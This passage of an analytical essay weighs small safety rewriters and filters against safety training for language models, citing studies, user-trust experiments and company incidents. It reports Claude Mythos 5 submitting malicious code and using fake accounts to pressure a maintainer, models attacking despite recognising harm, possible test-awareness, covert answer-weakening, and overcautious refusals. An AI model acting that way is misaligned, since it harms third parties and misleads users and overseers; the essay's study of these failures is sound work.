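| DPO | +49.1% | +0.1% |

Aligner also beat RLHF and DPO when the researchers used three public datasets, so the result did not depend on one set of corrections. In the first and last rows, though, the methods effectively tie on harmlessness.

This is the closest published test of rewriting against safety training, but it is weak evidence about current models. Alpaca-7B was a weak model with no safety training, so a rewriter that had learned partly from GPT-4 may well have been the better writer. A small rewriter has no such advantage over a frontier model, whose answers have much more accuracy and detail to lose.

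Training methods have also improved. None of the methods compared with Aligner used a reward like OpenAI's, which gives credit for a helpful refusal, and Ji and colleagues found that RLHF and DPO often made Alpaca overcautious. In Liu and colleagues' later test, however, small rewriters made DPO-trained models less helpful, though those rewriters had poor training data. Neither study settles whether training the strong model or rewriting its answers keeps them more helpful.

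### Advice from a weaker model

A small model can also advise without writing the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strong model writes a draft, the weak model comments on it, and the strong model revises the draft with those comments in its prompt. The weak model can help without solving the problem, for example by pointing out a missing condition or the need for a safer response.

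Their main test of reasoning models used 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen3-1.7B, the critic, solved 40.00% by itself. Qwen3-8B solved 71.67% alone and 75.00% after reading the critic's comments. The gain of two problems, from 43 to 45, could easily be chance. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of two or four attempts was right, the critic made no difference.

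With Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, accuracy rose from 50.51% to 51.99% on GPQA and from 61.61% to 72.11% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

The strong model revised its answer only when it had a critic, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the comments and how much from a second try. To test the effect of bad advice, Jin and colleagues reused comments that had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. IFEval accuracy still reached 68.29%, compared with 61.61% for a first draft, so most of the gain on that test may come from revising at all. On GPQA, when the model had 16 attempts at each question, the bad comments left the score slightly lower than with no critic.

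Advising should still cost less ability than rewriting. Let x be the question and y₀ the first answer. A rewriter produces the final answer y from

p_small(y | x, y₀)

A critic instead produces a comment c, and the strong model writes y from

p_strong(y | x, y₀, c)

If a rewriter gets a dose wrong, the user receives the wrong dose, whereas the strong model can still reject a critic's mistaken comment. The critic also doesn't have to reproduce paragraphs that were already right. The refiner-size study fits this account, since the size of the final writer mattered far more than the size of the critic.

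But a strong model doesn't always reject bad material. In Reitich's arithmetic test, Llama's accuracy fell by 16 points after it read solutions from a weaker model. Those were complete solutions, which may be more persuasive than a short comment. The strong model could also ignore a correct safety warning and repeat the harmful passage, so a system would still need to re-screen the result. Jin and colleagues did not test harmful requests.

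Advice also takes longer. At the speeds assumed earlier, the strong model needs 7.5 seconds for a 600-token draft and another 7.5 for the revision. A 60-token comment adds about a quarter of a second, so the total is roughly 15.2 seconds, compared with 9.9 when a small model rewrites the draft.

A system can avoid a second draft by advising the strong model before it answers. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a separate model assesses the question, blocks it if the risk is clearly high, and otherwise adds safety information to the strong model's prompt. Because the separate model runs before the answer is written, it can't point to a particular harmful sentence.

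*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written advice with 50 learned vectors placed before the user's prompt. The method trains these vectors using answers from a safer model and leaves the strong model's weights unchanged. The vectors add 0.003% to Llama 2 7B's parameter count. In tests on older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, they reduced toxic text and gender bias while keeping fluency close to that of the safer models. Such a patch is as easy to update as a small rewriter, but it works only if the developer can insert vectors into the model's input, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't allow.

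### Comparing the methods at equal harm

None of these studies compares safety training with rewriting on the same current strong model at the same rate of harm. OpenAI compared two kinds of safety training. Ji and colleagues compared training with rewriting, but on Alpaca-7B and without matching the harm rates.

Comparisons between methods need equal harm rates because every method can become safer by refusing more prompts. Sun and colleagues' model has two versions, and one is about three percentage points safer but refuses more than twice as many harmless prompts. Without equal harm rates, a researcher could make rewriting look better or worse than training just by choosing which version to test.

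A fair test would start with two copies of the strong model as it was before safety training. One copy would receive the best available safety training. The other would keep its weights unchanged and send its answers through a rewriter, which would revise only the answers chosen by a filter in one run and every answer in another. The researchers would adjust the training, the filter's threshold and the rewriter's instructions until people found the same share of harmful answers in each system, say one in 200 on a set of difficult prompts. They could then compare accuracy, lost detail, false and covert refusals, and waiting time on both ordinary and sensitive questions.

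Outside researchers could run this comparison on an open model, but only the developers of the strongest commercial models have the necessary copies. OpenAI's controlled experiment included two versions of one model that differed only in safety training. A third version, with a rewriter in place of that training, would have supplied much of the missing comparison.

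## What users see and whether they trust it

Researchers find lost detail by comparing a rewrite with the original answer, but users see only the rewrite. They may prefer it to a refusal without noticing that anything is missing, so their preference isn't enough to decide whether a company should tell them about the edit.

### Vague answers and refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how 480 people in the United States reacted to different kinds of refusal. Each participant judged eight responses while playing assigned roles. For the question of how to make fire without matches, for example, the role was either a camper or someone planning to destroy evidence. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question in advance: a full answer, a vague answer and three kinds of refusal.

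The vague answer is most like a poor rewrite because it seems cooperative, contains only general information and gives no sign that anything has been left out. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
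| Vague answer | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with related information | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Participants clearly preferred the vague answer to any refusal. They noticed that it gave them less, rating it 1.34 points below the full answer for complying with the request. But when asked how open the chatbot seemed about what it chose to disclose, they rated the vague answer slightly higher than a refusal that gave its reason, so a covert refusal can seem as honest as an open one.

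Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people in harmful roles reacted worse to refusals than people in harmless ones, but their figures suggest the opposite. Their regression includes a term for whether the response suited the role, which in this design is already determined by the role and the response together, so the coefficients can't be interpreted separately. Adding them gives a drop in satisfaction, compared with a full answer, of 3.94 points for a flat refusal in harmless roles and 2.95 in harmful ones. For a vague answer, the drops are 1.56 and 1.25. Legitimate users therefore seem to gain more than malicious ones when a vague answer replaces a flat refusal.

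This is only indirect evidence about rewriters, because GPT-4o wrote each vague answer from the question instead of editing a stronger model's text. A real rewrite may contain factual errors or awkward joins between old and new passages. The participants also rated each response immediately, without having to use it. Someone who relies on a vague answer about medicines may be less satisfied later.

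### Satisfaction with wrong answers

Users can also be fairly satisfied with an answer they suspect is wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people the responses to 18 general questions. Some responses were correct, some were deliberately wrong and, for most participants, two or four were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response, and the accuracy of all but the refusals, from 1 to 5.

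Users rated correct answers about 0.8 points higher than wrong ones for both accuracy and satisfaction. Their satisfaction with refusals was much lower, roughly 1.6 points below wrong answers. A rewriter that introduces a factual error would therefore score higher on satisfaction than a filter that blocks the answer, so a developer who judges a rewriter by user satisfaction could miss the errors.

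Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. With two refusals in 18 responses, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Refusals didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate, so participants apparently didn't take them as a sign of care. The reasons given were missing or conflicting information, and people might react differently to a safety reason.

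Neither study tested telling users that a second model had edited an answer, or visibly retracting text after they had started reading it. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), earlier studies found that when a system apologises and takes responsibility after a failure, this can affect users' trust. But a retraction may follow a false alarm, and the system would then have to explain in its apology why it removed a good answer.

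### Silent changes in commercial products

In September 2024, Microsoft announced a preview of a feature called correction in Azure AI Content Safety, which also contains the harm filter used by Hu and colleagues. The feature finds and corrects claims in an AI system's output that have no basis in the connected data sources, according to the Microsoft blog post *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024). *New Microsoft Safety Tools Fix AI Flubs, Detect Proprietary IP* (ETCentric, 2024) quotes Microsoft's promise to fix such errors "before users see them".

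Like a safety rewriter, Microsoft's correction tool replaces the first version of a text before the user can read it. But it aims for factual accuracy and can check the text against documents, which a safety rewriter normally lacks. Experts still warned that it could make people trust AI too much. Tech Economy's *Microsoft unveils correction tool to tackle AI hallucinations but experts urge caution* reported that Mike Cook, a researcher at Queen Mary University, feared a false sense of security. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, argued that inventing facts is an inherent part of how these systems work.

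The Decoder reported that, at best, 0.1% to 1% of the targeted errors remained after correction, but noted that this does not make 99% of the text error-free. Users could similarly overestimate what a safety rewriter checks. If a product advertises its answers as checked for safety, people may assume that the check also covered any doses in them.

OpenAI switched models instead of editing text. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, set out a plan to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. Later that month, users noticed the switches and complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models for single messages on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that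 ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying users were furious at being moved off the model they preferred. They could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened. One user complained of "silent overrides" and said the model picker had become "basically UI theater".

Unlike a rewriter, the second model in a safety router answers the user directly and doesn't have to preserve another model's text. It may also be the more capable of the two. The complaints still show that some regular users notice when a different model writes the answer. In the forum thread *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user described changes in tone, depth and intensity. The user had seen a "GPT-5 used" label but couldn't tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or mislabelled the answer. An unexplained label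 can therefore add to the confusion. Forum posts can't show what share of users noticed or minded.

OpenAI has since worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the default model's own responses to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. For some cybersecurity and biology requests, OpenAI now shows users a message that extra safety checks may take time, and lets them retry with a faster but possibly less capable model.

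A closer parallel to silent rewriting came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and the company reversed it the next day.

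Judging by Anthropic's description, no separate rewriter was involved, but users were in the same position because they got an answer that looked normal but was worse than the model could have given. The protests were mainly about a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document, so they show what people thought of the policy but not whether anyone could recognise a weakened answer. They also show that a rare intervention can damage trust well beyond the requests it affects.

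Anthropic now tells users about such switches. With Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, users see a notice at each switch and a label showing which model answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a less capable model.

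### When the user and the model remember different answers

A chatbot usually receives the earlier conversation again with each new message. A system with a rewriter must therefore store either the upstream model's original answer, which the user never saw, or the rewrite, which came from a different model.

In the painkiller example, the first answer included advice to get help after more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours, even without symptoms. The rewrite gave no figure and mentioned getting help if the user felt unwell. Suppose the user now writes that they have taken ten 500 mg tablets today, feel fine and assume they needn't do anything. They have taken 5 g, so they need medical help.

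| Answer stored in the history | What the upstream model may reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Get help now, as I said earlier | The user looks back and finds different advice |
| Rewrite | Get help now, and sorry for my earlier mistake | The model apologises for words it didn't write |
| Rewrite | You should be fine unless you feel unwell | The model repeats the rewriter's mistake |
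| Rewrite, with a note that a safety system edited it | Get help now, because the edited advice was incomplete | The user learns of the edit only after relying on it |

These replies are invented, and a strong model would probably give the right advice in each case. The danger is greater when the rewriter changes something the upstream model can't check, such as a detail from a document that is no longer in the conversation.

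Storing the first answer also lets the upstream model see any harmful text it contained. A user could ask the model to repeat its last message word for word, and the filter would have to catch the same material again. Storing the rewrite avoids this, but with always-on rewriting, every earlier answer in the history was written by the small model. If those answers are vague, the upstream model may start to imitate them. Campbell and colleagues used five-turn conversations to measure speed, and similar conversations could show whether later answers become vaguer or contradict earlier ones.

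Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the company's developer interface handles a related problem, when a filter stops one model and another takes over. The response contains a marker that records both models and the reason for the switch, and the developer must keep it in its original place when sending the history back. The second model works from the same text that the user could see. If the application was already showing the first model's text as it arrived, the second model continues from it. Otherwise, the system drops the unfinished text and the second model starts again.

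The same rule would be a reason to store the rewrite. Anthropic also tells developers to send the conversation back without the reasoning that the first model produced before the switch. A rewriting system would need a similar step, because the upstream model's reasoning may contain the answer that the rewriter removed.

A question that triggers a safeguard can keep causing problems later in the conversation. Anthropic warns that if a user switches back to the original model, the old request may trigger the safeguard again. A filter that reads the whole conversation could likewise flag harmless follow-up answers and send them all to the rewriter.

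A short note to the upstream model could reduce these problems. OpenAI uses a related method in ChatGPT, where a separate model writes brief factual summaries of earlier warning signs for use in rare, high-risk situations. A rewriting system could similarly note that it had removed, say, a dose limit, so that the upstream model would have a record of what the user hadn't seen. The note shouldn't repeat harmful details, or it would bring back the text the rewriter removed.

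### Rewriting silently or with a notice

The best argument against notifying users is that notices help attackers. If a notice appears whenever the filter flags an answer, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding Fable 5's limits, saying that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. The company had expected invisible safeguards to be narrower and to affect few legitimate requests, but it later called this "the wrong tradeoff".

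Not telling users about edits also avoids interrupting them over trivial ones. If the rewriter runs on every answer, nearly every answer could carry a notice, and users would soon ignore it. The preference for vague answers in Zheng and colleagues' study does not clearly support leaving out the notice, because participants did not know that the vagueness was deliberate, and their ratings can't show that they would have agreed to it.

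Users most need a notice when the rewrite has removed something useful. Without one, a user may take a vague answer as complete and not think to ask a pharmacist about the missing dose. The same applies to the crisis resources that some rewrites dropped in Hu and colleagues' audit. A notice also helps users report false alarms that the company might otherwise never discover.

In selective rewriting, the case for notifying users outweighs the annoyance. At the rate in Hu and colleagues' replay of real traffic, the system would flag only about one answer in 875, so most people would rarely see a notice. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that explanations work best when they are rare, though even the low rate in their study was one refusal in nine responses. Notices still carry a risk from attackers, but they need not identify the words that triggered the filter.

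A notice that says "edited for safety" could create the false confidence that experts feared from Microsoft's correction feature. For the painkiller answer, a better notice would tell the user that a safety system had shortened the answer and removed the dose limit, and that a pharmacist could tell them the limit. The developer shouldn't rely on the rewriter alone to write this notice, since a model that doesn't recognise that a detail is important may also fail to report removing it. The program that checks for missing helplines could also check for missing numbers, and the notice could list both.

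## Whether a rewriter weakens the case for training the strong model well

If a cheap rewriter or filter removes most of the harm that users see, a developer has less to gain from expensive safety training. It might then put less effort into its upstream model, and the resulting weakness would show only in cases the rewriter or filter doesn't cover. Researchers could check for this by testing upstream models with the rewriter or filter off. If the worry is right, a developer's models should become more harmful after it adds one, or improve more slowly than those of similar developers without one.

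An argument about incentives shows only that developers could neglect training. Showing that they have requires evidence about their models or spending.

### What a rewriter saves in training

Training a rewriter instead of the upstream model appears to save the most training resources when the upstream model is large. Ji and colleagues write that for a 70-billion-parameter upstream model, DPO needs 11.25 times the training resources of the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, and RLHF needs 22.5 times. For a 7-billion-parameter upstream model, the ratios are only 1.125 and 2.25. The ratios grow in proportion to the upstream model's size because the rewriter stays the same size.

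RLHF uses up to four models at once: the one in training, a critic that predicts its scores, a reward model that scores its answers, and a frozen reference copy that keeps it from changing too much. Ji and colleagues assume that all four are the same size and that the software splits the trainable ones across several processors. They don't show the calculation, but their ratios match a count in which a frozen model needs an eighth as much as one in training:

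- DPO, with one trained and one frozen model: (1 + 1/8) × 70/7 = 11.25
- RLHF, with two trained and two frozen models: (2 + 2/8) × 70/7 = 22.5

An eighth is realistic for memory, because a common training setup stores about eight times as much data for a model in training as for one that only runs. The ratios therefore probably describe memory. If so, they leave out the number of training steps, the labour of writing corrections and the computing the rewriter uses on every answer. That computing can soon exceed what the developer saved.

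A rewriter also replaces only the safety part of training. Developers use RLHF to make models follow instructions and write well too, so a company that dropped safety training would still need most of the same equipment. It might benefit more from avoiding the loss of reasoning ability and the false refusals that safety training can cause.

### How much a layer reduces the benefit of training

Let b be the share of the upstream model's answers that are harmful, m the share of those that are still harmful after the layer, and u the share of use that never passes through the layer. The overall share of harmful answers is

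H = b[(1 − u)m + u]

The term in brackets measures how much lowering b reduces harmful answers overall. Without a rewriter it equals 1, so training that prevents 100 harmful answers from the strong model means 100 fewer overall. If the term is 0.1, the same training means only ten fewer. The table gives the term's value for several combinations.

| Harm that passes the layer (m) | u = 0 | u = 1% | u = 5% | u = 20% |
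|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.650 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.145 | 0.280 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.208 |

Suppose an upstream model gives a million answers, of which 2% are harmful. Without a rewriter, training that halves this rate prevents 10,000 harmful answers. With a rewriter that covers 95% of use and lets through 10% of the harmful answers it processes, the same training prevents only 1,450. If the training costs the same in both cases, the developer gets about a seventh of the benefit for its money, so the worry that a rewriter weakens the case for training is arithmetically sound.

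Real layers may weaken the incentive much less. The filter in the main test by Hu and colleagues missed 30 of 46 harmful answers, a miss rate m of about 65%. A layer with that miss rate removes only about a third of the benefit of safety training.

The layer matters more if a company works to a fixed limit, such as releasing a model only if no more than 0.1% of all answers are harmful. Without a layer, the upstream model has to meet that limit by itself. With m at 10% and u at 5%, an upstream model that gives harmful answers 0.69% of the time would pass, so the company could stop safety training that model much earlier.

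However good the layer is, the bracket cannot fall below u. A developer who tests only the finished product could miss this, because those tests measure m and leave out all use without the layer. With m at 1% and u at 5%, a developer relying on those tests would conclude that safety training keeps only 1% of its value, when it really keeps about 6%.

The formula also counts all harm equally. If harm outside the layer is ten times as serious, the 10% and 5% combination gives a bracket of 0.595 instead of 0.145, and most of the incentive returns. The formula assumes, too, that training removes every kind of harmful answer equally. It therefore overstates the value of training that mostly removes blatant answers, which the filter would have caught anyway, and understates the value of training that removes subtle ones.

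### Use that the layer does not cover

A developer's staff may use a new model for months before the public does, and the product's safeguards may not cover that use. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on one such case, in which the company limited internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

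If the upstream model's weights are open, anyone can download it and run it alone, even if the developer publishes a rewriter alongside it. For people who run the model alone, u is 1 and the rewriter doesn't reduce the value of safety training. But this affects the developer's decision only if the developer cares about harm done with copies it doesn't run.

Agents raise u in a different way. Hu and colleagues note that a filter on the response cannot prevent tool actions a model takes before the check. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database, and the agent deletes thousands of records before writing its report. The rewriter receives only the report, so it could make the wording more careful but could not restore the records. For agents, u therefore has to cover chances to do harm, not just answers.

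A developer could lower u by adding a separate layer that checks each action before it runs. Unlike a rewriter, this layer would have to judge commands and file changes instead of prose.

### Why the layer needs a well-trained model behind it

Hu and colleagues attribute the good results of filtering answers partly to the upstream models' own safety training. In the main test, those models gave harmful answers to only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts. If a badly trained model had given harmful answers to all 618 and the filter had missed the same share, about 400 would have reached users instead of 30.

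The filter would probably have caught a larger share, because many of the extra answers would have been blatant. But even if it missed only 10%, about 60 harmful answers would have got through, twice as many as in the real test. The formula gives the same result, since H is proportional to b for any m and u. A layer that works well behind a carefully trained model can therefore be inadequate if the model is trained carelessly.

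In a selective system, safety training also reduces the number of answers that are rewritten. Each time the filter catches a harmful answer, the user waits longer and probably loses some detail. A lower b therefore also benefits a developer who cares about quality, but the formula leaves this out because it measures only harm.

Filters also reduce a model's ability. In September 2026, Anthropic sold one set of weights as two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with stronger safeguards on Fable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The post attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A company whose model loses this much performance has a commercial reason to make its safety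 layer intervene less often.

The same post reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, which answers when the safeguards block the main one. A rewriter's own failures also add to m, so a developer who adds a rewriter has another model to train well.

### Using rewrites to train the upstream model

A rewriter can also make safety training easier. Each rewrite gives the developer the user's question, the upstream model's answer and a version that should be safer. The developer can use these examples to train the upstream model to write the safer version itself, which also benefits users who have no rewriter.

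Ji and colleagues tried this over three rounds with Alpaca2-7B, a small model without safety training. In the ordinary version, they trained it in each round with RLHF or DPO on a public preference dataset. In the other version, they used the same preferences to train an Aligner, had the Aligner rewrite Alpaca2-7B's answers, and trained Alpaca2-7B to prefer the rewrites. They report that ordinary training made the model more helpful but left its answers unsafe, while training on the rewrites improved safety and raised helpfulness in every round.

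They attribute the difference to the source of the answers. Public preference data often compare answers unlike those the upstream model now gives, and the mismatch grows as training changes the model. A rewrite starts from the model's current answer, so pairs made from the two stay closer to what the model writes.

A second experiment tested whether a small rewriter could teach larger models. The table gives average scores on the two sets of safety questions, measured as wins minus losses against the model's original answers. The first row, which I added, gives the result of using the rewriter live, without training the upstream model.

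| Upstream model | Use of the rewrites | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Shown to the user | +36.6% | +58.9% |
| Alpaca-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Supervised fine-tuning | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
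| Alpaca2-70B | Supervised fine-tuning | +8.2% | +61.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning made Alpaca-7B about as harmless as live rewriting did and added no delay, but it improved helpfulness less than half as much. RLHF and DPO made the model much less helpful than before. Ji and colleagues attribute this drop to cautious answers that contain less information.

The test of larger models, called weak-to-strong correction, was weaker than its name suggests. According to a note under the original table, the uncorrected answers in the training data came from Alpaca-7B. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models therefore seem to have learned from corrections of a weaker model's answers, not their own.

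None of these models resembles a current frontier model. Training a frontier model on a small rewriter's text could teach it to leave dose limits and helplines out of every answer, including those that no filter would have flagged. A developer who wanted to train on rewrites would first have to discard those that had lost useful content.

### What one developer's choices show

Anthropic's recent decisions give some evidence of how a company handles safeguards and training together. None of them involves a rewriter, so they are relevant to the incentive argument only by analogy.

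When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the safeguards conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly", and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This layer therefore helped Anthropic release the model sooner, as the example with a fixed limit would predict. But the stated danger was misuse of the model's cybersecurity skills. Defenders need the same skills, so more safety training would not necessarily have replaced the safeguards.

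Anthropic still sells one model in two forms. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Some customers use the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so u is above zero by design. This doesn't show how much effort went into training the model.

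Later that month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He said the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, a better filter cannot replace careful training, because the two address different risks.

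Anthropic's actions partly fit that view. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

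This is some evidence against neglect, since a company with strong safeguards still accepted a delay partly for the sake of alignment. But the account comes from the company's chief executive, and it doesn't show how much of the six weeks went to alignment or what the company would have done without its filters. The release pause could even encourage neglect, because if poor classifiers delay a launch, managers have a strong reason to move people onto classifiers, possibly from work on training.

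The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continued. He thought the model behind this figure slightly underestimated the postponement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

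Amodei also describes an incentive that the formula leaves out. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. Such pressure could reward careful training even when a filter hides its benefits from users, but only if outsiders can tell that the training was careful. If they test only the finished product, they may reward the filter instead.

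The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for the much more capable systems that companies are trying to build. If he is right on both points, timing is part of the incentive problem, because a filter prevents most of the harm that could embarrass a company now, while the benefit of better training comes mainly with later models.

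### A strong model with its safeguards off

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows what can happen outside the rewriting layer. In July 2026, AISI gave several models the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The models had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

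In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. If those 43 runs are among the 122, the other models did so only once in 79 runs. The upstream model evidently matters a great deal when the safeguards are off, though weaker models may have been less able to carry out such an attack.

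AISI's researchers then replayed the task in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A rewriter would have had nothing to correct in those answers, because they were already right and the fault was in the model's actions.

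The incident can't show that safeguards had led Anthropic to neglect training, or what would have happened with every safeguard on. Better training also isn't the only remedy. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls secure test environments essential because they must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

### What evidence of neglect would look like

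No case described here shows a developer cutting back safety training because it had a filter or rewriter. To look for one, an evaluator could test each new upstream model with the layer on and off, using the same questions and agent tasks. If results stayed good with the layer on but got worse with it off, the layer would be hiding a decline that testing only the finished product could not reveal.

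A decline would still not prove that a developer had neglected safety training, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same tendencies. The evaluator would need to compare models of similar ability from developers who rely on such layers to different degrees. Records of how many people and how much computing each developer assigned to safety training would help to show whether the developer had neglected the work or the work had become harder.

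Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in the replayed incident because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, tests with the layer off would underestimate b.

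Some of the necessary access may come from regulation. Amodei proposes requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. An assessment at that stage would cover the upstream model before a customer-facing rewriter could hide its faults.
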